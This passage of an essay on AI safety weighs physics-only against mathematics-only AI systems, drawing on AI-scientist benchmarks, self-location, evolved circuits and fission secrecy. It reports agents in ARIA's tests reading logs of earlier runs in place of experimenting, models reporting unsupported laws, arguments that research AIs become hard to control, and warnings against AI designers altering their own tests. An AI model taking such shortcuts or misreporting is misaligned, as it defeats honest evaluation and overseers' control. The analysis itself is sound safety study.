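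Describing an everyday situation formally is also surprisingly hard. Davis (2018), in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, asked whether software could check arguments that connect physical theory with observation. As an exercise, he formalised a well-known puzzle: two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at 75 and 25 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150. The trains meet after an hour, so the bird flies 150 miles. Davis had 30 years' practice with such notation but still needed several hours, largely because "flies back and forth" required long and complicated axioms. A proof checker could confirm the answer of 150 miles, but it would not flag the unrealistic assumption that a bird flies at 150 miles per hour and turns round instantly.

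### Five worlds with invented laws

Real experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often test AI systems on simulated ones. They also invent the laws, because the real ones appear in a language model's training data and the model might reproduce them instead of discovering them from the experiments.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports a test of AI that tries to discover physical laws. Two ARIA staff members, Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha, built an AI system called Albert, according to ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026).

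Albert consists of several agents, which are programs that let a language model decide on each step and use tools to carry it out. An Explorer makes the first measurements. A Theorist then proposes several explanations and an experiment to test each one, a Director chooses between them, and a Technician runs the chosen experiment. These three repeat their work until the Director considers the theory complete or 24 hours have passed. A Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long.

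ARIA placed Albert in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five rules that would be very strange on Earth, and three to six instruments. ARIA kept the rules secret so they would not end up in the training data of later models.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules, but with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found only two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Physics was harder for both models, and neither found more than three of the five rules. At least one rule was missed by every model that ARIA tried.

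The scoring was generous in two ways. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model finds three rules in 30 per cent of its runs, the best of three runs will contain three rules about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent could safely add guesses to its answer. But an agent got no credit for finding part of a rule. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and these results include no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

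In the early runs, some agents could see logs or shared folders from previous attempts, and sometimes tried to read these instead of doing new experiments. This problem may matter more for safety than the scores. ARIA did not consider the behavior irrational, since old logs are useful evidence, but it made the results meaningless as a test of discovery. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

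The invented physics contained no information about those logs. The agents could look for them because they had access to files and, as general language models, already knew what logs are. A physics-only system with the same access would probably not have known what to look for, at least at first. Domain restriction might have helped here, but isolating the runs worked without it.

ARIA also gave Albert the more practical task of mixing 40 base compounds into a material of the highest possible quality, with a charge for every experiment. Albert did not have to explain why a mixture worked. A system can design something useful, or harmful, without discovering the laws behind it.

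### Newer models and altered laws

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on a wider range of models, using 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In some worlds, gravity weakened with distance in an unusual way, and in others, invisible particles pulled on the visible ones. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), a model had to predict new movements accurately and explain them well. The best of the eleven leading models tested passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden.

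*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models could find real physical laws and altered versions of them, whose formulas had been changed while keeping the units consistent. The models received the results of four experiments from each version and had to find the exact formula. For 20 classic laws, nine models succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time on average with the real versions, but never with the altered ones. For relations from research papers published between April and September 2026, which the models were unlikely to have read, they averaged 21.3 per cent with the real versions and 8.9 per cent with the altered ones.

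Four experiments are rarely enough to identify an exact formula, so the models were probably recognising the classic laws from memory. The altered formulas may also have been harder, since some had extra terms or different exponents. But the researchers also altered the recent relations, and the gap there was much smaller, which suggests that familiarity explains a large part of the gap for the classic laws.

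This result illustrates how knowledge of physics differs from knowledge of mathematics. Mathematics alone does not favor a real law over an altered one of the same complexity, so a system with only mathematical knowledge should do about equally well on both. A system with knowledge of physics has an advantage on real laws and may be at a disadvantage on altered ones.

Letting models design their own experiments helped only some of them. On altered versions of recent relations, the success rate of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, rose from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent, while that of the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3 to 1.4 per cent.

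In all of these tests, the models knew there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues did not tell their models this. They placed 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, told them to explore freely and gave them up to 100 turns. One version of the room had ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law.

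In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing an object briefly paused the force. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start to move again, postponed its planned test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls to find out. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, as expected if the balls swap colours.

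GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and fully supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 named the right law just as often, but its experiments never fully supported its reports. Even in the room with ordinary physics, about 36 per cent of reports made false claims about altered laws or gave unsupported explanations. Another language model judged all the reports, which adds some uncertainty to these figures.

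When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. It succeeded in only 4.8 per cent of runs when it could not build tools, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because it still stopped after about 40 turns.

These low scores may not last. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Every leading system had scored below 1 per cent when the games first came out. The games are not equivalent to the tasks that produced the low scores, however, because players have to act on the rules but not state them. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which covers several sciences, AI agents made more accurate predictions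 than human scientists but fell well short of them in scientific insight, much as the orbit model predicted the planets' motion without learning Newton's law.

### Could an AI have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that uses real physics. According to Willison, Hassabis asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

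In May 2026, five researchers published a more detailed proposal called the Einstein test. A committee would choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and assemble everything known before it. The AI would train on this material and then try to solve the problem that led to the breakthrough. The instructions would need to avoid drawing attention to facts that seem important only in hindsight. The test would end when the AI stated that it had finished, presented a wrong answer as correct, or gave up.

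The AI could also ask a team of experts, acting as its research assistants, for experimental results. They would supply any data that scientists of the period had or could have collected. If the equipment of the time could not do what the AI asked, the AI could propose another method, which the team would have to carry out. The test therefore requires people to follow an AI's instructions, even though it is about the past. The proposal includes no results.

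Michael Hla has come closer to a real test. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, mainly on text written before 1900. The standard version's training data also included some later text, so he built a stricter version from a base model trained without it. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes the stricter version.

Hla then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model received evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal, and had to reason about why the old theory failed. This gives the model a lot of help, because physicists in 1900 did not know which of their many puzzles would overturn the existing theories. If the scoring favours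 answers that resemble modern physics, the training also reveals part of the solution.

Later knowledge can enter the training data by accident too. A modern introduction to an old book might mention a later war. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for this that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the model's cutoff suggest a leak. Wrong answers prove little unless the model does well on earlier events, since a model that remembers nothing would also get them wrong. Willison wrote about another historical model whose training text goes up to 1931. That is too late for Hassabis's test because general relativity was already well known by then.

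Developers of a physics-only system would face a harder version of this problem, because most texts have a publication date, but no label shows which sentences in a physics text reveal something about people. A model trained on old text is not physics-only either, since text from 1900 also contains a lot of information about people.

### The argument that language models cannot make the leap

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail Hassabis's test. He distinguishes between induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from premises), and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot perform the kind of abduction that led to general relativity.

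His argument relies on how little evidence there was against Newton's theory. The main anomaly was a small extra shift in Mercury's orbit. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds round the Sun in a century (415 orbits), so an error of 43 arcseconds was less than one part in ten million. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It might also have explained the shift with an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did at the time.

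Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would not feel gravity while falling. This led him to the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which became one of the premises of general relativity. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's premises but could not have come up with the premises. He attributes this to a lack of physical experience and suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

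Zahavy's example is persuasive about the limits of fitting data, but less so about the limits of language models. He grants that an AI might have noticed the conflict between Newton's theory and the constant speed of light, which was one of Einstein's reasons for looking for a new theory. Zahavy did not test whether a model could then propose a solution. His single case shows that Einstein found physical experience useful, but not that it was necessary.

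In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about AI's creativity. They cite an AI that combined methods from two fields to disprove a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another that found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. *The Socratic PAUSE* similarly describes the limit as open to debate, because laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions from AI-generated hypotheses.

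Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI that had successfully introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework. The AI discoveries in physics that they listed were new solutions, predictions and formulas. They thought the hardest part was judging which of many new ideas deserves years of work, and physicists seldom write down how they do this. They also doubted that Lean would help much, since it works from fixed axioms and is not designed to detect when those axioms need replacing. They proposed software in which an AI would try out temporary axioms, derive their consequences and revise the axioms when the consequences conflict with data.

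Tests such as Albert and GPT-1900 could help explain why no AI has yet made such a discovery. If AI systems find simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover old theories without leaks, but still cannot produce new principles, the remaining laws of physics may be too complex or too hard to test. Shalyt and colleagues would consider that a valuable result in itself. So far, AI systems have performed poorly in invented worlds, which suggests that their own limitations are at least part of the reason.

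If Zahavy is right, a system that can invent new physics would need practice at acting in a realistic world and observing the results. This would make it less safe, because it would have a richer world model than a system that only reads equations. Zahavy thought mathematicians make leaps too, but in the abstract world of formal systems, so a mathematics-only system could get its practice without learning about the real world.

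### What training on physics teaches beyond physics

Domain restriction works less well if training a system on physics also improves it at other subjects, and the evidence suggests that it does. P1 is a family of language models trained with reinforcement learning on physics olympiad problems. Its developers reported in 2025 that the models had also improved at mathematics and programming.

This result is not very surprising, because olympiad problems require algebra, careful planning and checking for mistakes. P1 also started from general language models, which had already been trained on text about programming and people. Training on physics may have strengthened skills they already had, so the result does not show that a system trained only on physics would learn to program. Better programming also does not involve new knowledge about people.

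Rewarding a system for successful experiments might teach it the broader skills of noticing what it does not know and choosing actions to find out. The system could use these skills to learn about a laboratory's staff if it had a reason to and a way to reach them. A theorem prover also learns to search, but its search results come from a proof checker and contain no information about people.

### Does new science require goals in the world?

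Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argued that the danger comes from what research requires, whatever subject the system works on. They considered AI systems that could speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or of curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so developers can specify only the outcome they want. They compared this to asking someone for a cake without providing a recipe.

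A project of this size also runs into many unforeseen obstacles. To overcome them, a system must keep finding new ways to reach the outcome, so Barnett and Gillen expected it to behave roughly as if it had a goal in the world. They also argued that current training methods reward behaviour without determining what the system aims for. Its goal could therefore differ from the one its developers wanted, and the persistence that makes it good at research would make it hard to control.

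Their examples of large scientific projects include both the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so they did not exempt mathematics. But a proof succeeds if a checker accepts it, whatever happens outside the computer, while a cancer treatment succeeds only if patients recover.

A critic on an AI safety forum thought that much of science could be similarly self-contained. A chess program plays very effectively to win, but only within the game, and it doesn't resist being turned off. Developers could likewise reward an AI for good scientific ideas without rewarding it for their effects on the world. The critic agreed that an AI able to build a fusion rocket would be dangerous by default, but thought that one that designed the rocket from general principles, without adjusting the design to bring about a particular event, probably would not be. The critic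 expected training to produce the second kind if the problems allowed it, because ignoring the future is simpler than predicting it.

A defender of Barnett and Gillen's argument doubted that an AI could solve useful problems without considering the real world and the people in it. A good rocket design has to work when people build it, so the designer must consider things like the weak points that a real factory will leave in the metal. Current simulations are not good enough for this, and improving them would require experiments. People would also have to judge whether an idea was scientifically valuable. Their judgements depend on what they find useful and convincing, so the training would reward the AI for taking people into account.

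Both sides accepted that chess and formal proofs are problems an AI can solve without considering the future of the real world. The critic also conceded that a fully automated scientist would be dangerous, and defended only an assistant that leaves the experiments to people. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether such an assistant could do valuable work. Engineers already design many products using computer simulations, which suggests that it could in some fields, but they do not yet design fusion rockets this way.

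Albert's early runs are slight evidence against the critic's view. Its agents had the self-contained task of finding the rules of a simulated world, but some looked for the answers outside that world. A chess program can't do this because it can only make chess moves. An AI physicist that can open files or send instructions to a laboratory has many more options.

As a compromise, the defender suggested that the AI could design its rocket for an imaginary world that resembles the real one closely enough for the design to work. The critic largely accepted this but warned against making that world too complete, for example by including people who might try to stop the construction. A physics-only system would meet this condition, since its world would contain metal and plasma but no opponents. Its developers would still have to build the rocket to find out whether the imaginary metal behaved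 like real metal.

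## Physics and the machine the system runs on

Physics covers the semiconductors that AI systems run on, so a system that studies physics may learn how its own hardware works, which mathematics alone would not teach it. This is one of the more obvious reasons to consider physics the riskier subject, and it is why Alice, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, told her machine nothing about its hardware. Running computers do emit unintended physical signals that can carry information. But a system could understand transistors perfectly without knowing anything about the particular computer it runs on.

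### Three kinds of hardware knowledge

To make plans about its own hardware, a system would need to know how computers work in general, what one particular computer is like, and that it runs on that computer.

The general part is device physics. In the most common type of transistor, for example, the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Any broad collection of physics texts will explain this, along with how memory stores electric charge and why chips heat up.

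Machine facts are facts about a particular computer, such as which chips it contains, how they connect and what software they run. The laws of physics do not imply these facts, just as they do not imply where the Earth is. Physics texts contain few of them, although a paper on chip design might describe the model of processor the system uses. Even a complete blueprint would omit the slight differences that manufacturing creates between chips. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, engineers use these differences to create an ID for each chip.

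A system has self-location if it knows which computer it is running on. Even a full description of that computer would not tell the system this, because the description would be just as accurate if another program were running there. But a system with a list of the world's computers needs only a few dozen more bits to identify its own, so developers could easily reveal this information by accident, for example in a note about where they trained the model.

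| | Mathematics-only system | Physics-only system | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device physics | No | Yes, if its data covers electronics | Yes |
| Machine facts | Only if people supply them | Few, unless its data includes them | Some, from public documents |
| Self-location | No | No, unless its data gives it away | Partly, since developers often tell it which model it is |

A physics-only system therefore knows more about hardware than a mathematics-only one, but probably less than an ordinary chatbot.

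### How an agent could find itself in its own model

The formal counterpart of self-location is naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent and carries out its computations. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains why Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's standard for the ideal learner, does not solve this problem. Solomonoff induction treats the learner as something outside the world that receives data through a narrow channel, although real learners are made of the same matter as everything else.

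The difficulty appears in a more modest version of the method, where the learner considers only worlds that a computer could simulate in at most a million steps between observations. To compare all these worlds, the learner itself must take more than a million steps. Any world that contains the learner therefore takes more than a million steps to simulate, so the learner never considers it and in effect gives its own existence a probability of zero.

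Soares also described a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or break a code and take all ten. Breaking the code requires a lot of computation, which produces heat, and the box destroys every prize if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. An agent that thinks only about the code will prefer ten prizes to one. To choose well, it needs device physics (computation produces heat), machine facts (how much heat its computer produces) and self-location (the computer beside the thermometer is the one doing the thinking). The usual mathematical description of an agent cannot represent this game because it assumes that the agent affects the world only through the actions it chooses, and not through its thinking.

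An agent in the world needs a way to connect its data with its model. Bensinger called these connections bridge rules in *Naturalized Induction*, a series of posts on the problem. Suppose an AI examines its own chip under a microscope and finds transistors at either a high or a low voltage. Its data consists of ones and zeros, so it still needs a rule for which voltage corresponds to a one. The rule is short, but the physics of transistors does not determine it, since engineers could have chosen the opposite convention.

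The agent cannot adopt bridge rules just because they fit its data. If the rules can be arbitrarily complicated, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to one of the agent's observations. If the rules must be extremely simple, it may conclude that the world has the same structure as its data. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* adds that rules suited to one kind of hardware might fail when the agent moves to another.

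Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different approach in 2021, which Kosoy explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Roughly, their agent starts with its own source code and considers which programs the universe is running. It can then look for itself among them.

Models such as GPhyT already have simple bridge rules connecting their data to a fluid, because their developers decided that one input represents pressure and another temperature. To locate itself, a system would need a rule connecting its own calculations to a computer. Suppose its training data included temperatures from the room that houses its servers. If it also had a record of when its calculations were heaviest, it might learn that the room warmed up at those times. Without that record, it would treat the servers like any other source of heat.

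An AI doesn't need a solution to naturalized induction to locate itself. People learn which body is theirs without a theory, mostly by moving and seeing what happens. A system that chooses actions and observes the results could perhaps locate itself the same way.

### An oracle with no idea of itself

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes once hoped to build a powerful AI without self-location. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he proposed a system that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, web pages and other data, and whose world model contains no concept of "me". To find a cure for cancer, users would search the finished model for the most likely course of events in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try that cure themselves.

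This is almost the opposite of domain restriction. Byrnes's oracle would have detailed knowledge of people, computers and AI research, and would lack only the knowledge of which thing in the world it was. If it read in the news that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, it would not conclude that it was that project, even if it was. Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information implies a first-person point of view. He thought such a system could not plan to protect itself or manipulate its users, because it would not know that it existed. Programmers would enforce this ignorance by keeping data about the world strictly apart from data about the system's own workings.

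Commenters doubted that anyone could build it. One pointed out that a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Training for accurate predictions might therefore produce an unwanted self-model, and the commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples was doubtful. He had assumed that a computer using Solomonoff induction on the whole internet would not represent itself, but the program it chose as the best explanation might.

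Another commenter argued that a system without self-location could still do harm. They imagined a program whose only aim is to fill its memory with zeros. It might find by chance a flaw that let it write zeros into other programs' memory, and then repeat what worked. The commenter also recalled a real system that won a competition by taking so much memory that its rivals on the same computer ran out.

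Byrnes replied by distinguishing trial and error from planning. Bacteria evolve by keeping changes that happen to work, while a person can predict that something will work before trying it. He thought elaborate disasters, such as an AI seizing a power grid, would almost never happen through trial and error because they require too many unlikely steps. Planning them requires a model of the real world and, he argued, knowledge of how one's own actions affect it. Planning within a game is different because even a brilliant chess move is physically an ordinary pattern of switching transistors.

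Just over two weeks later, Byrnes replaced this proposal with another in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). He now called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary", though he had not completely given up on it. He also said that enforcing it might make a system worse at understanding the world, since knowing how one came to believe something is useful. He preferred other limits, such as fixing all the training data in advance and letting the system only answer questions. He later lost enthusiasm for that approach too.

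The commenters' first objection is weaker for a system trained only on simulated physics. The system's predictions do not affect a recorded simulation of a fluid, so knowledge of itself would not make those predictions more accurate. But if the system chose its own experiments, its data would depend on its choices, and a model of itself could become useful.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

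The experiment in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) supports the commenter who worried about trial and error. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits people can rearrange by loading new settings. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It was meant to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

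This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson did not provide one. The circuit could use only a ten-by-ten square of the chip's logic cells. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson left the design to a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution:

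1. The program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified the settings of all 100 cells.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each kind.
3. It scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones.
4. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly changing strings from the current group, with a preference for those that had scored well.
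5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 with the new group.

After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, he held the outputs of as many as possible constant without spoiling the result, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. In the clearest case, the cell's own output was not sent to any other cell. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

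The chip's designers intended each cell to perform logic, with outputs of either 0 or 1. The search scored only the final voltage, so it kept any physical behaviour that improved the score, whether or not the designers had intended it.

The circuit was also fragile. It worked across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which the search had taken place, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another 100 rounds of searching there restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that the search would favour circuits that did not depend on one chip's peculiarities.

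### The oscillator that became a radio

A later experiment produced circuits that used signals from outside the apparatus. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

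Random arrangements of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search something to build on. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough during the two-thousandths of a second when the equipment measured the output. The circuits used metal tracks on the board as an aerial, though nobody had put them there for that purpose.

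Even the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. The circuits did not oscillate in a simulation that included the small unintended electrical effects the researchers expected.

Bird and Layzell concluded that a simulation could not realistically have produced the radio. Programmers must decide in advance which effects to simulate, and nobody designing an oscillator would have included the computers across the room. Testing designs in simulation, as Drexler suggested, therefore prevents a search from using physical effects the programmers overlooked, but the search may still exploit mistakes in the simulator.

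### How far this weakens the contrast

Neither search contained any knowledge of physics. Each changed some settings, measured the result and kept what scored well. A system with no knowledge of physics, including a mathematics-only system, could therefore still exploit the physics of its hardware.

Both experiments were unusual, however, because the search could rewire the circuit itself and its score came from a physical measurement. Training a theorem prover normally changes the numbers that represent the network and does not change the chip's wiring. The score depends on whether a proof checker accepts the proof. As long as the computer works correctly, a warmer room or a different chip does not make an invalid proof valid, so training gives no advantage to proofs that depend on such things.

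The difference shrinks if developers also reward speed. A program's running time depends on the machine's memory, processor and other workloads. A mathematics-only system that was rewarded more for faster proofs could therefore come to rely on quirks of its computer without representing that computer. Developers could avoid this by counting the steps in a calculation instead of timing it.

Knowledge of physics could still help a system plan. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 circuits (50 in each of 5,000 rounds), and most were failures that anyone could have seen on the oscilloscope. A system that understood device physics might find a physical effect by calculation and need far fewer attempts, so people would have less chance to notice. To use the effect on its own computer, it would also need facts about that machine and to know that it is running there, which physics does not supply.

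Soares drew the broader lesson from the radio that highly intelligent systems may earn rewards in ways their designers never considered. This applies equally to mathematics, where a carelessly chosen score could reward trivial theorems. The radio circuits did well partly because Layzell had chosen to reward noise.

### AI that designs chips

Restricting an AI's knowledge of hardware has become less practical because AI systems now design hardware. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a more informed version of Thompson's method. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people give the system a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, and the best correct versions become the basis for further changes. Thompson's search changed bits at random, but a language model can draw on what it has read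 about electronics.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers reported in 2025 that it had simplified a circuit for hardware accelerators, which are chips that speed up AI calculations. The circuit was for TPUs, Google's own accelerators, which also run Google's language models. AlphaEvolve had therefore improved the kind of hardware it runs on, but it did not need that information to do the task.

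Some of this work does not require physics either. A logic circuit combines simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT. For example, the expression "(A and B) or (A and not B)" always has the same value as A, whatever the laws of physics are, so a designer can replace four operations with a plain wire. A mathematics-only system could find such simplifications, and so improve real computers, without being told that computers exist.

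Designing a complete chip takes more physical knowledge. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported that their AI agent had designed a working processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. The agent produced a full layout ready for manufacture, and the design met its timing requirements at 1.48 billion cycles per second. The researchers compared the processor's performance with that of a 2011 Intel laptop chip. They used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so they did not produce a physical chip.

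Two months later, the same team's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an agent that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. The team acknowledged that the earlier agent had a limited understanding of timing and needed very precise instructions. Some people in the industry had suggested that similar processors in the language models' training data made the first task easier. In October, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) combined design by AI agents with tests on FPGAs, the type of chip that Thompson used. Processors are usually much more robust than his circuit because they keep signals close to 0 or 1 and use a clock to coordinate them.

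Chip design also shows the limits of proof. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) explains that a formal proof can establish that a circuit's logic meets its specification, but not that signals will arrive on time once the components have been placed and wired. Timing analysis can check the timing but not the logic, and neither method can replace tests of the finished device. A one-line change to a circuit's description can affect the layout of much of the chip. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version.

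Wang considers it especially dangerous to let an AI designer alter the tests of its own design until the design passes. He recommends that people control the acceptance criteria and that any change to them go through a separate review. These safeguards would help whether or not the AI knew that the chip might run a copy of the AI.

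## What the history of nuclear physics shows

Nuclear physics is the best-documented case of knowledge of physics leading to dangerous capabilities. Scientists discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with bombs based on that discovery. But some governments that had detailed plans for a bomb still needed years to build one. The history therefore helps distinguish what physicists could work out from theory and what required factories, materials and practice.

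### The attempt to keep fission secret

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, or fission, and release energy. If each fission releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would never work, and suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

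Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

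By March, Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, barely enough for a chain reaction. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, Szilard later wrote that he had little doubt "the world was headed for grief".

Szilard and his friends then devised a plan that would protect scientists' careers as well as the secret. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Wigner wrote to Dirac asking for support, and two prominent British physicists agreed to help. Niels Bohr cooperated too, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from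 military experts.

Joliot's team refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team expected rivals to publish first if they waited. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought would come long before any bomb. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. Finally, the American press had already reported that a group in Washington had seen neutrons from fission. These neutrons were of a different, harmless kind, but a news agency confused the two kinds. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), mentions only a reason like the last one, that a letter had reached a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

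On 22 April 1939, French physicists published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the news may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The estimate had this influence because its readers already knew the theory that made it important.

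### Recognising a dangerous result

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his paper on reactors, and Fermi measured how strongly a common material absorbs neutrons, which determines whether it is useful in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on the material. They spent the rest of the war trying to obtain enough of a much rarer substitute. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

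Nobody in 1940 understood the forces inside nuclei well enough to calculate this figure, so physicists had to measure it. A mathematics-only system could not have supplied it either, but a physics-only system trained on tables of nuclear measurements would have looked it up.

A different problem arose in June, when two physicists at Berkeley, who had not connected their work with fission, published the first step of a process that could produce another bomb material. Szilard had recently persuaded a physicist at Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted the rest of the process. The Princeton physicist had not realised how useful the prediction would be for a bomb. Developers who wanted to remove dangerous physics from an AI system's training data would have the same problem, because they would have to recognise results that look harmless until someone combines them.

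The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. These protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. But by then a year and a half had passed since the discovery of fission, and several governments were already interested.

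### Physics that is secret from its creation

After the war, Congress replaced this voluntary system with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the production of bomb material a government monopoly and created a category called Restricted Data. According to *Born secret*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the category covered all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy until officials released it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors but kept Restricted Data.

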